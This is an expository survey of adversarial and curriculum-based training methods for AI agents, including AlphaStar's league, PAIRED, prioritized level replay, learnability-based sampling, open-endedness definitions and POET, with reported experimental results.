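In 2019, DeepMind used a population on a much larger scale to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league with three kinds of agent in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

The main agents are the ones the designers want to keep. They play against themselves and against past players from the whole league, and they face the players that beat them most often more than they face the others. If one old player beats a main agent in 70% of games and another in 10%, the main agent plays the first seven times as often. Main exploiters play only the current main agents and look for their weaknesses. League exploiters play past versions of all players and look for weaknesses that the whole league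 shares.

Exploiters don't need to be good all-round players. The designers periodically reset them to their starting point so that they would find new specialised attacks, which the main agents then had to learn to defend against. All the agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

The finished agents placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find out what each part of the league contributed, using one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races.

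| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

The last column compares whole leagues, and a higher figure means a league is harder to exploit. The full league leads main agents alone by 284 Elo points, which would normally mean winning about 84% of games. The change in exploitability is larger, as expected from adding agents whose only purpose is to find weaknesses.

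Playing past opponents instead helped agents remember how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Agents trained only by self-play had a rating of 1519, nearly as high as the 1540 of agents that also played past versions. But their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that practised against old opponents. Agents that played only past versions, all equally often, avoided this forgetting but had a rating of just 1143.

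Although its opponents kept improving, the league also depended heavily on human players, who supplied most of the strategies that gave the agents a useful start. Each agent learned to imitate recorded human games before it competed, and was later penalised for straying too far from human play. In the smaller experiments, imitation alone gave a rating of 936, while reinforcement learning without human data reached 149, below the game's easiest built-in opponent. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

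AlphaStar's human opponents met it through anonymous matchmaking, so they couldn't study it over many games. Its ranking therefore doesn't show how well it would play if its opponents had practised against it.

Later work made the search for weaknesses more deliberate. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave exploiters specific goals and trained agents to model their opponents during a game. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, presents MAESTRO, which chooses the opponent and level together, favouring pairs that leave the learner furthest below the best result it could achieve. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately can miss these pairs, because an opponent may be especially difficult only on certain levels. DeepMind's XLand also varied the rules of the games.

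### Partners and strangers

Partners can also create new problems for each other. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a shared pasture, where each herder gains by grazing more animals but the pasture fails if everyone does so. Punishing overgrazing solves this problem but creates another, because each herder would prefer somebody else to do the punishing. In one experiment they cite, some agents learned to penalise others that took too much, which kept the group cooperating.

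Partners that train together also develop conventions. Two drivers can avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right, and training rewards either choice. If separate pairs settle on each side equally often, drivers from different pairs will clash half the time. With five such independent choices, they have only a 1 in 32 chance of agreeing on all of them. These mismatches don't affect training scores, because every pair cooperates perfectly in training.

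Lanctot and colleagues measured a similar effect in laser tag, a game with both competitive and cooperative elements. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, the average combined reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34%. The loss rose to 63% and 72% on the two larger maps, where agents could see less of the world.

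A parallel version of PSRO, which trains agents against a mixture of others, reduced these losses to 6%, 8% and 15%, but on two of the three maps the agents earned slightly less reward with their usual partners. Ten levels of training helped only slightly more than five.

Agents trained separately lost almost nothing in two other games. In one they collected apples, and in the other both received a reward when each had reached its own destination. Neither game required much coordination, so the agents had little need for conventions. Designers therefore have to test agents with unfamiliar partners on the task in question, because high scores with a familiar partner don't show how much an agent depends on that partner's habits.

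Language models can train as partners too. In CORY, a system from Zong and colleagues, one model answers a question and another revises the answer, and the two swap roles periodically. In WaltzRL, a critic receives a reward only if its advice improves its partner's next response. The critic therefore has to give advice that this particular partner can use, so it too could work poorly with unfamiliar partners.

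### Language models that play games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether playing games could improve a language model's reasoning about other subjects. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a small poker game), and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, with an instruction telling it which role it had. At the end of each game, the winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

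The two roles may not be equally easy, so the method keeps a running average, b, of the results for each role in each game. It then updates the model using the difference between the latest result, R, and that average:

A = R − b

In noughts and crosses, the first player has an advantage, so each role's average score is subtracted from the result. If first players average 0.3 and second players −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 of the 400 training steps.

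Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and general academic knowledge. None of these questions appeared in training. They also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, the average scores were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
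| None | 34.0 |
| Imitation, Kuhn poker only | 37.4 |
| Imitation, all three games | 39.7 |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 |

The largest gain was on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 42.4 to 61.6. The average score of a larger model from the same family rose from 39.5 to 49.6. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2 points.

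Imitation produced a gain more than half as large as that from self-play, so some of the benefit can come from seeing well-played games, without an adapting opponent. The small gain for Llama also suggests that games partly teach base models to set out an answer properly, which other models can already do. However, a version of DeepSeek-R1 already trained on reasoning problems also improved. Training with the same games but random results would help separate these explanations.

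When the models trained against an unchanging Mistral or Gemini model, they learned to exploit its habits and did worse than with self-play, where the opponent also adapts. Liu and colleagues also found examples of the models tackling mathematics problems with methods from the games, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

Much of the later work uses contests to make language models safer. Zong and colleagues describe MAGIC, a 2026 system in which an attacker and a defender converse over several turns, which exposes weaknesses that single prompts don't reveal. Other systems borrow from the earlier work on populations. One trains a defender against a varied group of attackers so it doesn't adapt to just one style, and another replays past failures so the model doesn't forget them.

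Researchers are still developing PSRO, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new policy as a program, so people can read the strategies in the population. This is hard to do with the neural networks in AlphaStar's league.

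## How hard should the next problem be?

Opponents and partners set problems for a learner as a side effect of their own training. A designer can also use a proposer whose only job is to set problems, but must then decide what to reward it for. Hillis rewarded his parasites whenever a sorting network failed. That worked partly because a good enough network can sort any list, so none of his test cases was impossible. Most tasks have impossible versions, and a proposer rewarded for every failure will tend to find them.

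In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a proposer built small mazes by placing the solver, the goal and a number of blocks. If it was trained to minimise the solver's score, it could wall off the goal. The solver then scored zero whatever it did, so it had nothing to learn from.

In another experiment, the proposer applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The limit on these forces rose gradually from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. From then on, the proposer could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of the run.

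### Reduced virulence

Even solvable problems can be useless. If every proposer beats every solver, all the scores tie and the populations disengage. Cartlidge and Bullock looked to biology for a remedy in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). Malaria can disable its host and still spread, because mosquitoes carry it to the next one. A cold spreads by contact, so it does better if its host stays active. They therefore rewarded proposers most when solvers succeeded a quarter of the time, and less when solvers did better or worse.

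They tested this rule in a game like "greater than". Each solver was a string of 100 bits, while each proposer had two strings and scored a point at every position where either string had a one. Random solvers average 50 ones and random proposers 75. In a typical run with ordinary rewards, the populations disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450. With three strings per proposer, they disengaged immediately and never recovered.

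Under the milder rule, every run with three-string proposers stayed engaged. The proposers also became better than those rewarded for every win, because they still had solvers that could challenge them. But the solvers didn't reach a perfect score, and Cartlidge and Bullock suggested that holding the proposers back might have caused this.

They also evolved sorting networks for 13 numbers, with 30 runs per setting. The milder rule helped most in populations of 25, and the benefit shrank as populations grew to 100. This fits their explanation, since a small population is more likely to disengage by chance, but they called the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

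Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge give an adjustable version of the rule:

f = 2x/v − x²/v²

Here x is the proposer's win rate and v is its virulence, which the designer sets between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/v)², so the reward peaks at 1 when x equals v. If v is 1, more wins always bring more reward, but if v is 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x) and the proposer does best by winning half the time.

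The solver's success rate, p, is 1 − x, so 4x(1 − x) is four times p(1 − p), the learnability score that reinforcement-learning researchers took up two decades later. The factor of four doesn't change which problems rank highest.

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's win rate | Reward at v = 1 | Reward at v = 0.75 | Reward at v = 0.5 | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
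| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

A moderate virulence can still reward impossible problems. At 0.75, a proposer that always wins scores as much as one that wins half the time. An unbeatable proposer scores zero only when virulence is 0.5.

The best value of v depends on how much easier the task is for one side, which can change during a run. The automatic version adjusts v in each generation to bring the proposers' average score towards a target, usually 0.56. With the recommended settings, if the average stayed at 0.9, v would take around 120 generations to fall from 1 to 0.5. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that this method evolved good sorting networks and maze solvers with much less computing than an archive of past opponents needed.

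### Regret

A win rate shows how well the solver does now, but not how well it could do. Regret measures the difference. Dennis and colleagues use it in what they call unsupervised environment design, where the designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm fills them in. Each completed version is a level. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

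regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the expected total reward and π* is the best possible policy for that level.

Suppose a proposer can choose from three mazes. In the first, a wall seals off the goal, so the solver and the best possible policy both score 0. The second is a familiar corridor, where both score 1. The third is a winding maze, where the best policy scores 1 and the solver scores 0.2. A proposer rewarded for the solver's failure picks the sealed maze. A proposer rewarded for regret, the gap between the best policy's score and the solver's, picks the winding maze, because regret is 0.8 there and 0 in the other two.

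Dennis and colleagues connect these choices to older rules for making decisions without knowing the odds. Picking levels at random, known as domain randomisation, follows Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely. Maximising the lowest score is Wald's maximin rule, and minimising the largest regret is Savage's minimax-regret rule.

### PAIRED's two solvers

The best possible score on a new level is usually unknown. PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues, estimates it by training a second solver, called the antagonist, alongside the one the designer wants to keep, called the protagonist. The proposer builds a level and both solvers attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The proposer and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

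The proposer gets no reward for an impossible level, because both solvers fail. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a similar idea from 1998, in which tests scored well if they were easy for a "friendly" population and hard for a "hostile" one.

PAIRED can also favour the easiest level that the protagonist fails. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal of a maze is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the 100 allowed steps used. The antagonist gets 0.91 for a 10-step solution and 0.55 for a 50-step one. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the proposer gets a higher reward for the shorter one. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the proposer has to build harder ones.

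Dennis and colleagues tested the trained solvers on human-designed mazes, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 40% of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18% at another called Maze. Solvers trained against a proposer that minimised their score succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels failed every time.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that the protagonist's largest regret is as small as possible if training reaches a Nash equilibrium where the proposer and antagonist couldn't gain even by changing their policies together. The two then act as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. If they could gain by changing together, the protagonist would still do at least as well as the antagonist on every level at a Nash equilibrium, but that guarantees little if the antagonist performs poorly.

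A second theorem gives two conditions under which a minimax-regret policy solves every solvable level. Some policy must be able to solve them all, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either group. The maze reward above doesn't meet the second condition. Rewards for success range from 0.1 to nearly 1, a spread of almost 0.9, but the worst success is only 0.1 above failure, which gets 0. The solver might still learn to solve every maze, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

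Both results describe ideal policies, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several agents learning together may never reach an equilibrium.

### Replaying and editing levels

A proposer that builds levels from scratch has to learn a lot. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) avoids this by generating levels at random and learning only which to revisit.

Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR, stores a limited number of high-scoring levels, along with each level's score and the last time the solver played it. At the start of each episode, it either generates a new level or replays a stored one without editing it.

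The score comes from the solver's own predictions. The solver has a value function, V, which predicts how much reward will follow from each state, s. After each step, the prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. PLR originally used the average size of these errors during the latest attempt. Large errors suggest that the solver still has something to learn about the level.

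Scores become out of date as the solver changes, so PLR also gives some priority to levels it hasn't used recently. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) sets out the rule:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(level) + ρ × P_stale(level)

If ρ is 0.3, a level with a 1% chance of being replayed based on its score and a 5% chance based on its age has a 2.2% chance overall. On Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, combining PLR with the previous best method raised scores on unseen levels by more than 76% over standard training.

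The original PLR has no minimax-regret guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) adapted PAIRED's theory to create a version that has one, called Robust PLR. The solver plays new random levels only so that the algorithm can score them. It learns only from replayed levels, so each update requires more play.

ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the solver on them, as Robust PLR does. It adds mutation by making small random edits, such as moving a block, to the levels it has just replayed. The solver plays each edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the store if its estimated regret is high enough. Difficult levels can therefore develop through a series of small changes. POET, an earlier method, keeps a population of solvers, but ACCEL trains only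 one and can run on one desktop graphics card.

### Do the scores find useful levels?

A level's true regret is unknown, so PLR and ACCEL usually rely on one of two estimates. Positive value loss averages the prediction errors in which the solver did better than expected. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, subtracts the solver's predicted values from the highest score it has achieved on the level.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task, using 2,500 levels with the solver's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels the solver had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the robot saw too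 little of its surroundings to predict its rewards accurately.

They instead used the learnability score directly, following Tzannetos and colleagues. The success rate, p, is the chance that the solver gets a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the expected improvement.

The method, called Sampling for Learnability (SFL), typically tries 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are random. Then SFL builds a new set.

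Rutherford and colleagues tested robustness by generating 10,000 solvable levels and retesting each solver on the ones where it did worst. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on its worst levels than the other methods did on theirs.

They also tried using the failure rate, 1 − p, as the score. When they removed unsolvable levels first, the score was close to true regret and performed about as well as SFL. Without that filter it did poorly, because it favoured impossible levels. This suggests the problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. But a designer can rarely check in advance which levels have a solution.

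SFL also needs extra attempts to measure each success rate. It applies only to environments without randomness and to tasks that the solver either completes or fails. Researchers have since used the same score to train language models to reason.

### Building levels during play

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) returned to estimating regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They noticed that positive value loss is high when the solver does better than expected, although the solver is more likely to do worse than expected on a hard level.

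Maximised negative advantage (MNA) identifies promising positions that the solver failed to use. Suppose a solver expects a score of 0.2 at the start of a maze, expects 0.7 after finding a key, and then gets lost and scores 0. If the prediction of 0.7 was accurate, the solver could have earned about that much, so the level has substantial regret. MNA averages such comparisons over the whole attempt.

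An overoptimistic prediction could give an impossible level a high score, so MNA gives a score of zero to any level the solver has never completed. This rule can also exclude very hard levels, because a solver that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Mead and colleagues also built DEGen, a proposer that creates each maze during play. The solver sees a five-by-five area in front of it, and DEGen fills in new squares just before they come into view. DEGen can therefore receive feedback on each part of the maze instead of a single score at the end, and it doesn't generate areas the solver never sees.

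They tested the methods on ordinary mazes and on mazes where the solver had to fetch a key to open a door. Few random mazes require the key. The table shows success rates on mazes designed by people, averaged over eight training runs. The sizes listed are those of the training mazes.

| Method | No key, 13×13 | Key, 13×13 | Key, 17×17 | Key, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – |
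| SFL | 88% | 68% | – | – |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | – |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

In the 13×13 mazes with keys, PLR with MaxMC did worse than random levels, so choosing levels by a poor score can be worse than choosing them at random. Changing only the score, from MaxMC to MNA, raised PLR's success rate from 29% to 84%. Building the maze during play also mattered. When a proposer used MNA but designed each maze in advance, its solvers succeeded in 34% of mazes without keys and 8% of mazes with them.

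DEGen's advantage is clearest in the largest mazes, while at 17×17 it was level with PLR. The comparison gave each method the same number of solver updates rather than the same computing time, and DEGen took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. The two larger sizes had half as many updates as the 13×13 mazes, which may explain part of the drop in the other methods' scores.

MNA was not the best score in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. ACCEL with MaxMC did best there, and DEGen was close behind. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so Mead and colleagues suggest that a preference for easier levels helps. ACCEL could also change the difficulty gradually by adding or removing one box at a time.

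### Regret that practice can't remove

Even an exact measure of regret can lead a proposer to choose the wrong levels. Regret compares the solver with a policy tailored to one level, but the solver may not be able to tell which level it is in.

Suppose a reward lies behind either a left or a right door, with no clue to which, and the solver can open only one. The best policy for each version scores 1, but a solver that opens the left door with probability q scores q in one version and 1 − q in the other. Its regret is therefore at least 0.5 in one of them, however long it trains. A proposer that maximises regret will keep choosing the doors over a maze with a regret of 0.3, even if practice could remove the maze's regret. The learnability score doesn't solve this problem, because a solver that picks a door at random succeeds half the time, which gives both versions the highest possible score.

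*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes a solution in stages. The solver and proposer first reach an equilibrium in the usual way. A new proposer then looks for high regret among the levels the earlier one didn't use. The solver improves on these levels while keeping its regret on the earlier ones, and the process repeats until it has covered every level. In the example, the solver would move on from the doors to the maze. Each stage provably keeps the original guarantee and never worsens the largest regret on the remaining levels. Like PAIRED's guarantee, this depends on reaching an equilibrium.

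Another approach is to reward the proposer for the solver's progress. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes SHED, a system in which the proposer sees the solver's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels and chooses what the solver trains on next. The proposer's reward is the total change in those scores, minus a penalty for uneven progress. For example, gains of 0.1 on each of two levels earn a higher reward than a gain of 0.3 on one and a loss of 0.1 on the other, although the total change is the same. The two doors would soon stop earning the proposer any reward, because practising on them doesn't improve the solver.

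Measuring progress is slow because the solver has to train for a while after each of the proposer's choices. Li and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to predict how the solver's scores would change, and used its predictions as extra training data for the proposer. They report that their method, SHED, outperformed earlier methods, including PAIRED and ACCEL, when the number of training levels was limited. The designer can also steer training by choosing the evaluation levels, since the proposer is rewarded only for progress measured on them.

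### Choosing two things together

A level's difficulty may depend on the opponent in it or on the solver's task. The table below gives invented regret values for a solver facing three opponents on three levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Opponent C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.30 | |

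Opponent B has the highest average regret of the opponents, and level 2 has the highest of the levels. Choosing the opponent and level separately therefore gives B on level 2, with a regret of 0.4. Choosing them together gives opponent A on level 1, with a regret of 0.6.

MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and levels together, looks for such pairs by keeping a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent. Samvelyan compared the solver's estimated regret against each opponent on 16 random levels in laser tag and car racing, and marked the pair chosen by averages and the pair with the highest regret. *MAESTRO* (2023) extends the minimax-regret guarantee to these pairs, again at equilibrium, and reports that the method beat several strong alternatives in both games.

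Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, applied the same reasoning to tasks and levels. Their system, ATLAS, gives the solver instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square" in a world of rooms, doors and objects. If the computer picks instructions and levels independently, most pairs are impossible. The level may have no red square, or the square may be behind a locked door whose key the solver can't reach.

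Solvers trained on random pairs completed almost no test problems. Solvers trained with versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL that scored each pair as a unit did much better. The two methods had similar average results, but solvers trained with ACCEL learned faster at first and usually did better on the hardest problems.

ATLAS can edit the level, the instructions or both. It can also build problems from a failed attempt. For example, if the solver reaches the ball but not the square, ATLAS can create an easier problem that ends at the ball, or a new one that starts there. In one version, every problem began with one room, one object and one instruction, and all the complexity came from edits. This version performed about as well as those that started with more varied problems.

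### When the solver stops learning

These methods all assume that a solver will learn from a well-chosen level. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex tasks, PLR kept giving high priority to levels the solver rarely completed. Meanwhile, the weights in the solver's network grew, and its value predictions became worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones.

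These faults can in turn affect which levels PLR chooses, because it bases its priorities on the solver's value predictions. A level may score high because the solver can still learn from it, or just because the predictions have become unreliable.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues improved the results of PLR, ACCEL and SFL without changing the rule for choosing levels or using more experience. They did this by capping the size of the weights in the part of the network that predicts value, and by having that part predict probabilities over a range of values instead of a single number. The levels that PLR replayed also had lower estimated regret, although their structure was about as complex as before.

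When training on the simpler tasks continued from two billion steps to five billion, the unmodified solver's scores fell while the stabilised solver's kept rising. Researchers who stop at two billion steps could therefore mistake a limit of the solver for a problem with the choice of levels.

On the most complex tasks, capping the weights alone worked about as well as making both changes. The changes also helped solvers trained on random levels, so adaptive curricula can't be the only cause of the problem. The experiments used one family of tasks and one learning algorithm, and they don't establish which fault in the network made the solver stop improving.

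## Can such a process keep inventing new kinds of problem?

A generator that marks each square of a 13-by-13 grid as wall or floor can produce more than 10^50 layouts, which is more than any learner could use up. But every layout is a maze, and a solver that has mastered mazes gains little from another one. Open-endedness is the continued production of new and learnable things, so it requires more than a huge number of variations.

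### A test based on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define this idea formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended to a given observer if its successive artefacts are both novel and learnable to that observer. An artefact can be anything the system produces, such as a level, a program or the latest version of an agent. The observer studies the first t artefacts and tries to predict a later one, number T. The prediction error is ℓ(t, T), and E is its average over any randomness in the artefacts.

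The sequence is novel if, for an observer who stops at any point, a less predictable artefact always lies further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if a longer history always makes an artefact easier to predict:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose an observer who has seen t artefacts has an average error of T − t on the T-th artefact. After seeing 10 artefacts, the observer has an error of 5 on the 15th and 10 on the 20th, so the sequence is novel. After 14 artefacts, the error on the 15th falls to 1, so the sequence is also learnable.

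A television showing random noise fails the test because it stops being novel once the observer knows how often each shade appears. After that, no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching to an unrelated channel, the sequence stays novel but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Game programs trained by self-play can pass this test. Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as their example and put chess programs in the same class. The artefacts are successive versions of the program. The program surprises expert players with winning moves that a professional would rarely make. These players do better against it after studying it, but later versions still beat them.

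Human science passes for similar reasons. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes each later one less surprising. Hughes and colleagues argue for these verdicts informally, without measuring anyone's prediction errors.

The formal conditions are easier to meet than these examples suggest. If a counter moves one step left or right at random each turn, the best forecast of its position at turn T is its position now, at turn t, and the average squared error is T − t, the number of turns still to come. This matches the earlier example, so the random walk is open-ended to anyone who wants to predict the counter's position. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, and few people would choose this one, but that leaves much of the question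 of what is interesting up to the observer.

### Different observers and time limits

Whether a system passes depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go, and judged each version of a program by its results against that strategy, would find nothing novel. An average player would find novelty early in training, but later versions would play too strangely to learn from. The observer must also set the measure of error without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, observers could ignore the system's artefacts and judge their own inventions.

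A process may also be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended, and attribute the limit to the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network. An observer's memory can also set the limit. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow.

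A system can pass the test without having explored its subject thoroughly. Researchers beat recreated versions of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Taylor's *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems* instead classifies novelty by how much a description of the system has to change to include it. An exploratory novelty fits the existing description, as when a new vertebrate species has a different number of vertebrae. An expansive novelty changes the description but uses the same concepts, as with a new species in an existing genus. A transformational novelty needs a new concept, as winged flight did when it first appeared.

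New mazes on a fixed grid are at most exploratory novelties. Taylor counts a steady supply of useful exploratory novelties as a kind of open-endedness, because a finite space can be too large to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. Banzhaf and colleagues, whose scheme Taylor adapted, do not consider this open-ended. Taylor also concludes that the usual rules for reproduction and selection explain only exploratory novelty, and that the other two kinds depend more on the building blocks and laws of the world in which evolution happens.

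### Novelty search and varied archives

A designer who wants new behaviour could try rewarding it directly. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that measuring progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. For example, if a maze has a dead end right beside the exit, a robot rewarded for getting close to the exit will tend to go into the dead end and stay there. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less its measure helps guide the search.

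Novelty search drops the objective and selects the individuals whose behaviour differs most from an archive of earlier behaviour. A common measure of novelty is the average distance to the nearest neighbours. If the behaviour is a robot's final position, and its three nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 3 metres away, its novelty is 2. Robots that crowd into the dead end soon score almost nothing. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than objective-based search on maze and two-legged walking tasks.

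Quality-diversity methods also select for performance, but only among similar individuals. They divide possible behaviours into niches, keep the best individual found in each, and test offspring from one niche in the others. One such system evolved pictures, with a niche for each category that an image classifier could recognise. A convincing picture in one category often descended from pictures in apparently unrelated categories. Researchers call these intermediate results stepping stones, because they make a later success possible without resembling it.

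Archives can also fill up. *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which Lehman and Miikkulainen repeatedly wiped out the simulated walkers in all but five niches. The populations recovered quickly and eventually filled more niches than populations without extinctions. Repeated extinctions favoured lineages whose offspring varied more, because they could spread into the empty niches faster.

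In all of these methods the world stays the same, which limits what they can find.

### The minimal criterion

In 2014, Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and their evolution must create new ways to meet it. Individuals must also make their own decisions about how to interact with the world, and the way the system represents them must not limit how complex they can become.

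In 2017, Brant and Stanley applied the minimal criterion to problems as well as solvers by evolving mazes alongside maze-solving neural networks. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. There was no further ranking, so a barely adequate solver was as eligible to reproduce as an excellent one. Within a single run, the mazes became more varied and complex, and the networks continued to solve them.

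Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, identify two weaknesses in this method that together allow difficulty to rise only by drift. Nothing pushes a network to improve on a maze it has already solved. The method also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little practice.

### POET

POET keeps the minimal criterion but gives each solver time to practise. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker crossing a two-dimensional landscape. The walker earns rewards for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A terrain counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

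1. POET starts with one pair, a flat terrain and a walker whose neural network has random weights.
2. Each walker trains on its own terrain. At every step, the computer tests 512 slightly altered copies of its network and moves the weights towards those that did better.
3. Once a walker scores at least 200, its terrain can reproduce. POET makes copies with random changes to the gaps, stumps or roughness.
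4. POET discards a new terrain if its walker scores below 50, which means it is too hard, or above 300, which means it is too easy. It gives priority to terrains that differ most from earlier ones.
5. From time to time, POET tests every walker on the other terrains, both as it is and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
6. When there are more pairs than the limit, which was 20 in the main experiment, POET removes the oldest.

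The lower limit of 50 is well below the 230 needed for success, so POET can keep a terrain that no walker has solved yet.

Transfer between terrains sometimes helped in ways a designer would be unlikely to plan. In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new terrain with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the upright walker replaced the croucher on the original flat ground. After more practice it scored 349 there, while the croucher reached 309 with the same amount of computing.

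Each run checked about 19,000 times for a better walker to replace the current one, and found one in roughly half of the checks. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off, POET solved none of the terrains in the hardest of their three categories.

### Training directly on the hardest terrains

The main control experiment tested whether the walkers needed POET. Wang and colleagues took difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same learning method, making five attempts at each terrain.

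| Terrain | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hillsides | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep steps down | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET's walkers scored at least 230 on all five. The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

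A second control used a conventional curriculum. It began with flat ground and, whenever the walker scored well enough, made the obstacles a little closer in difficulty to those of a chosen POET terrain. This often worked for terrains in the easiest category but failed on the harder ones.

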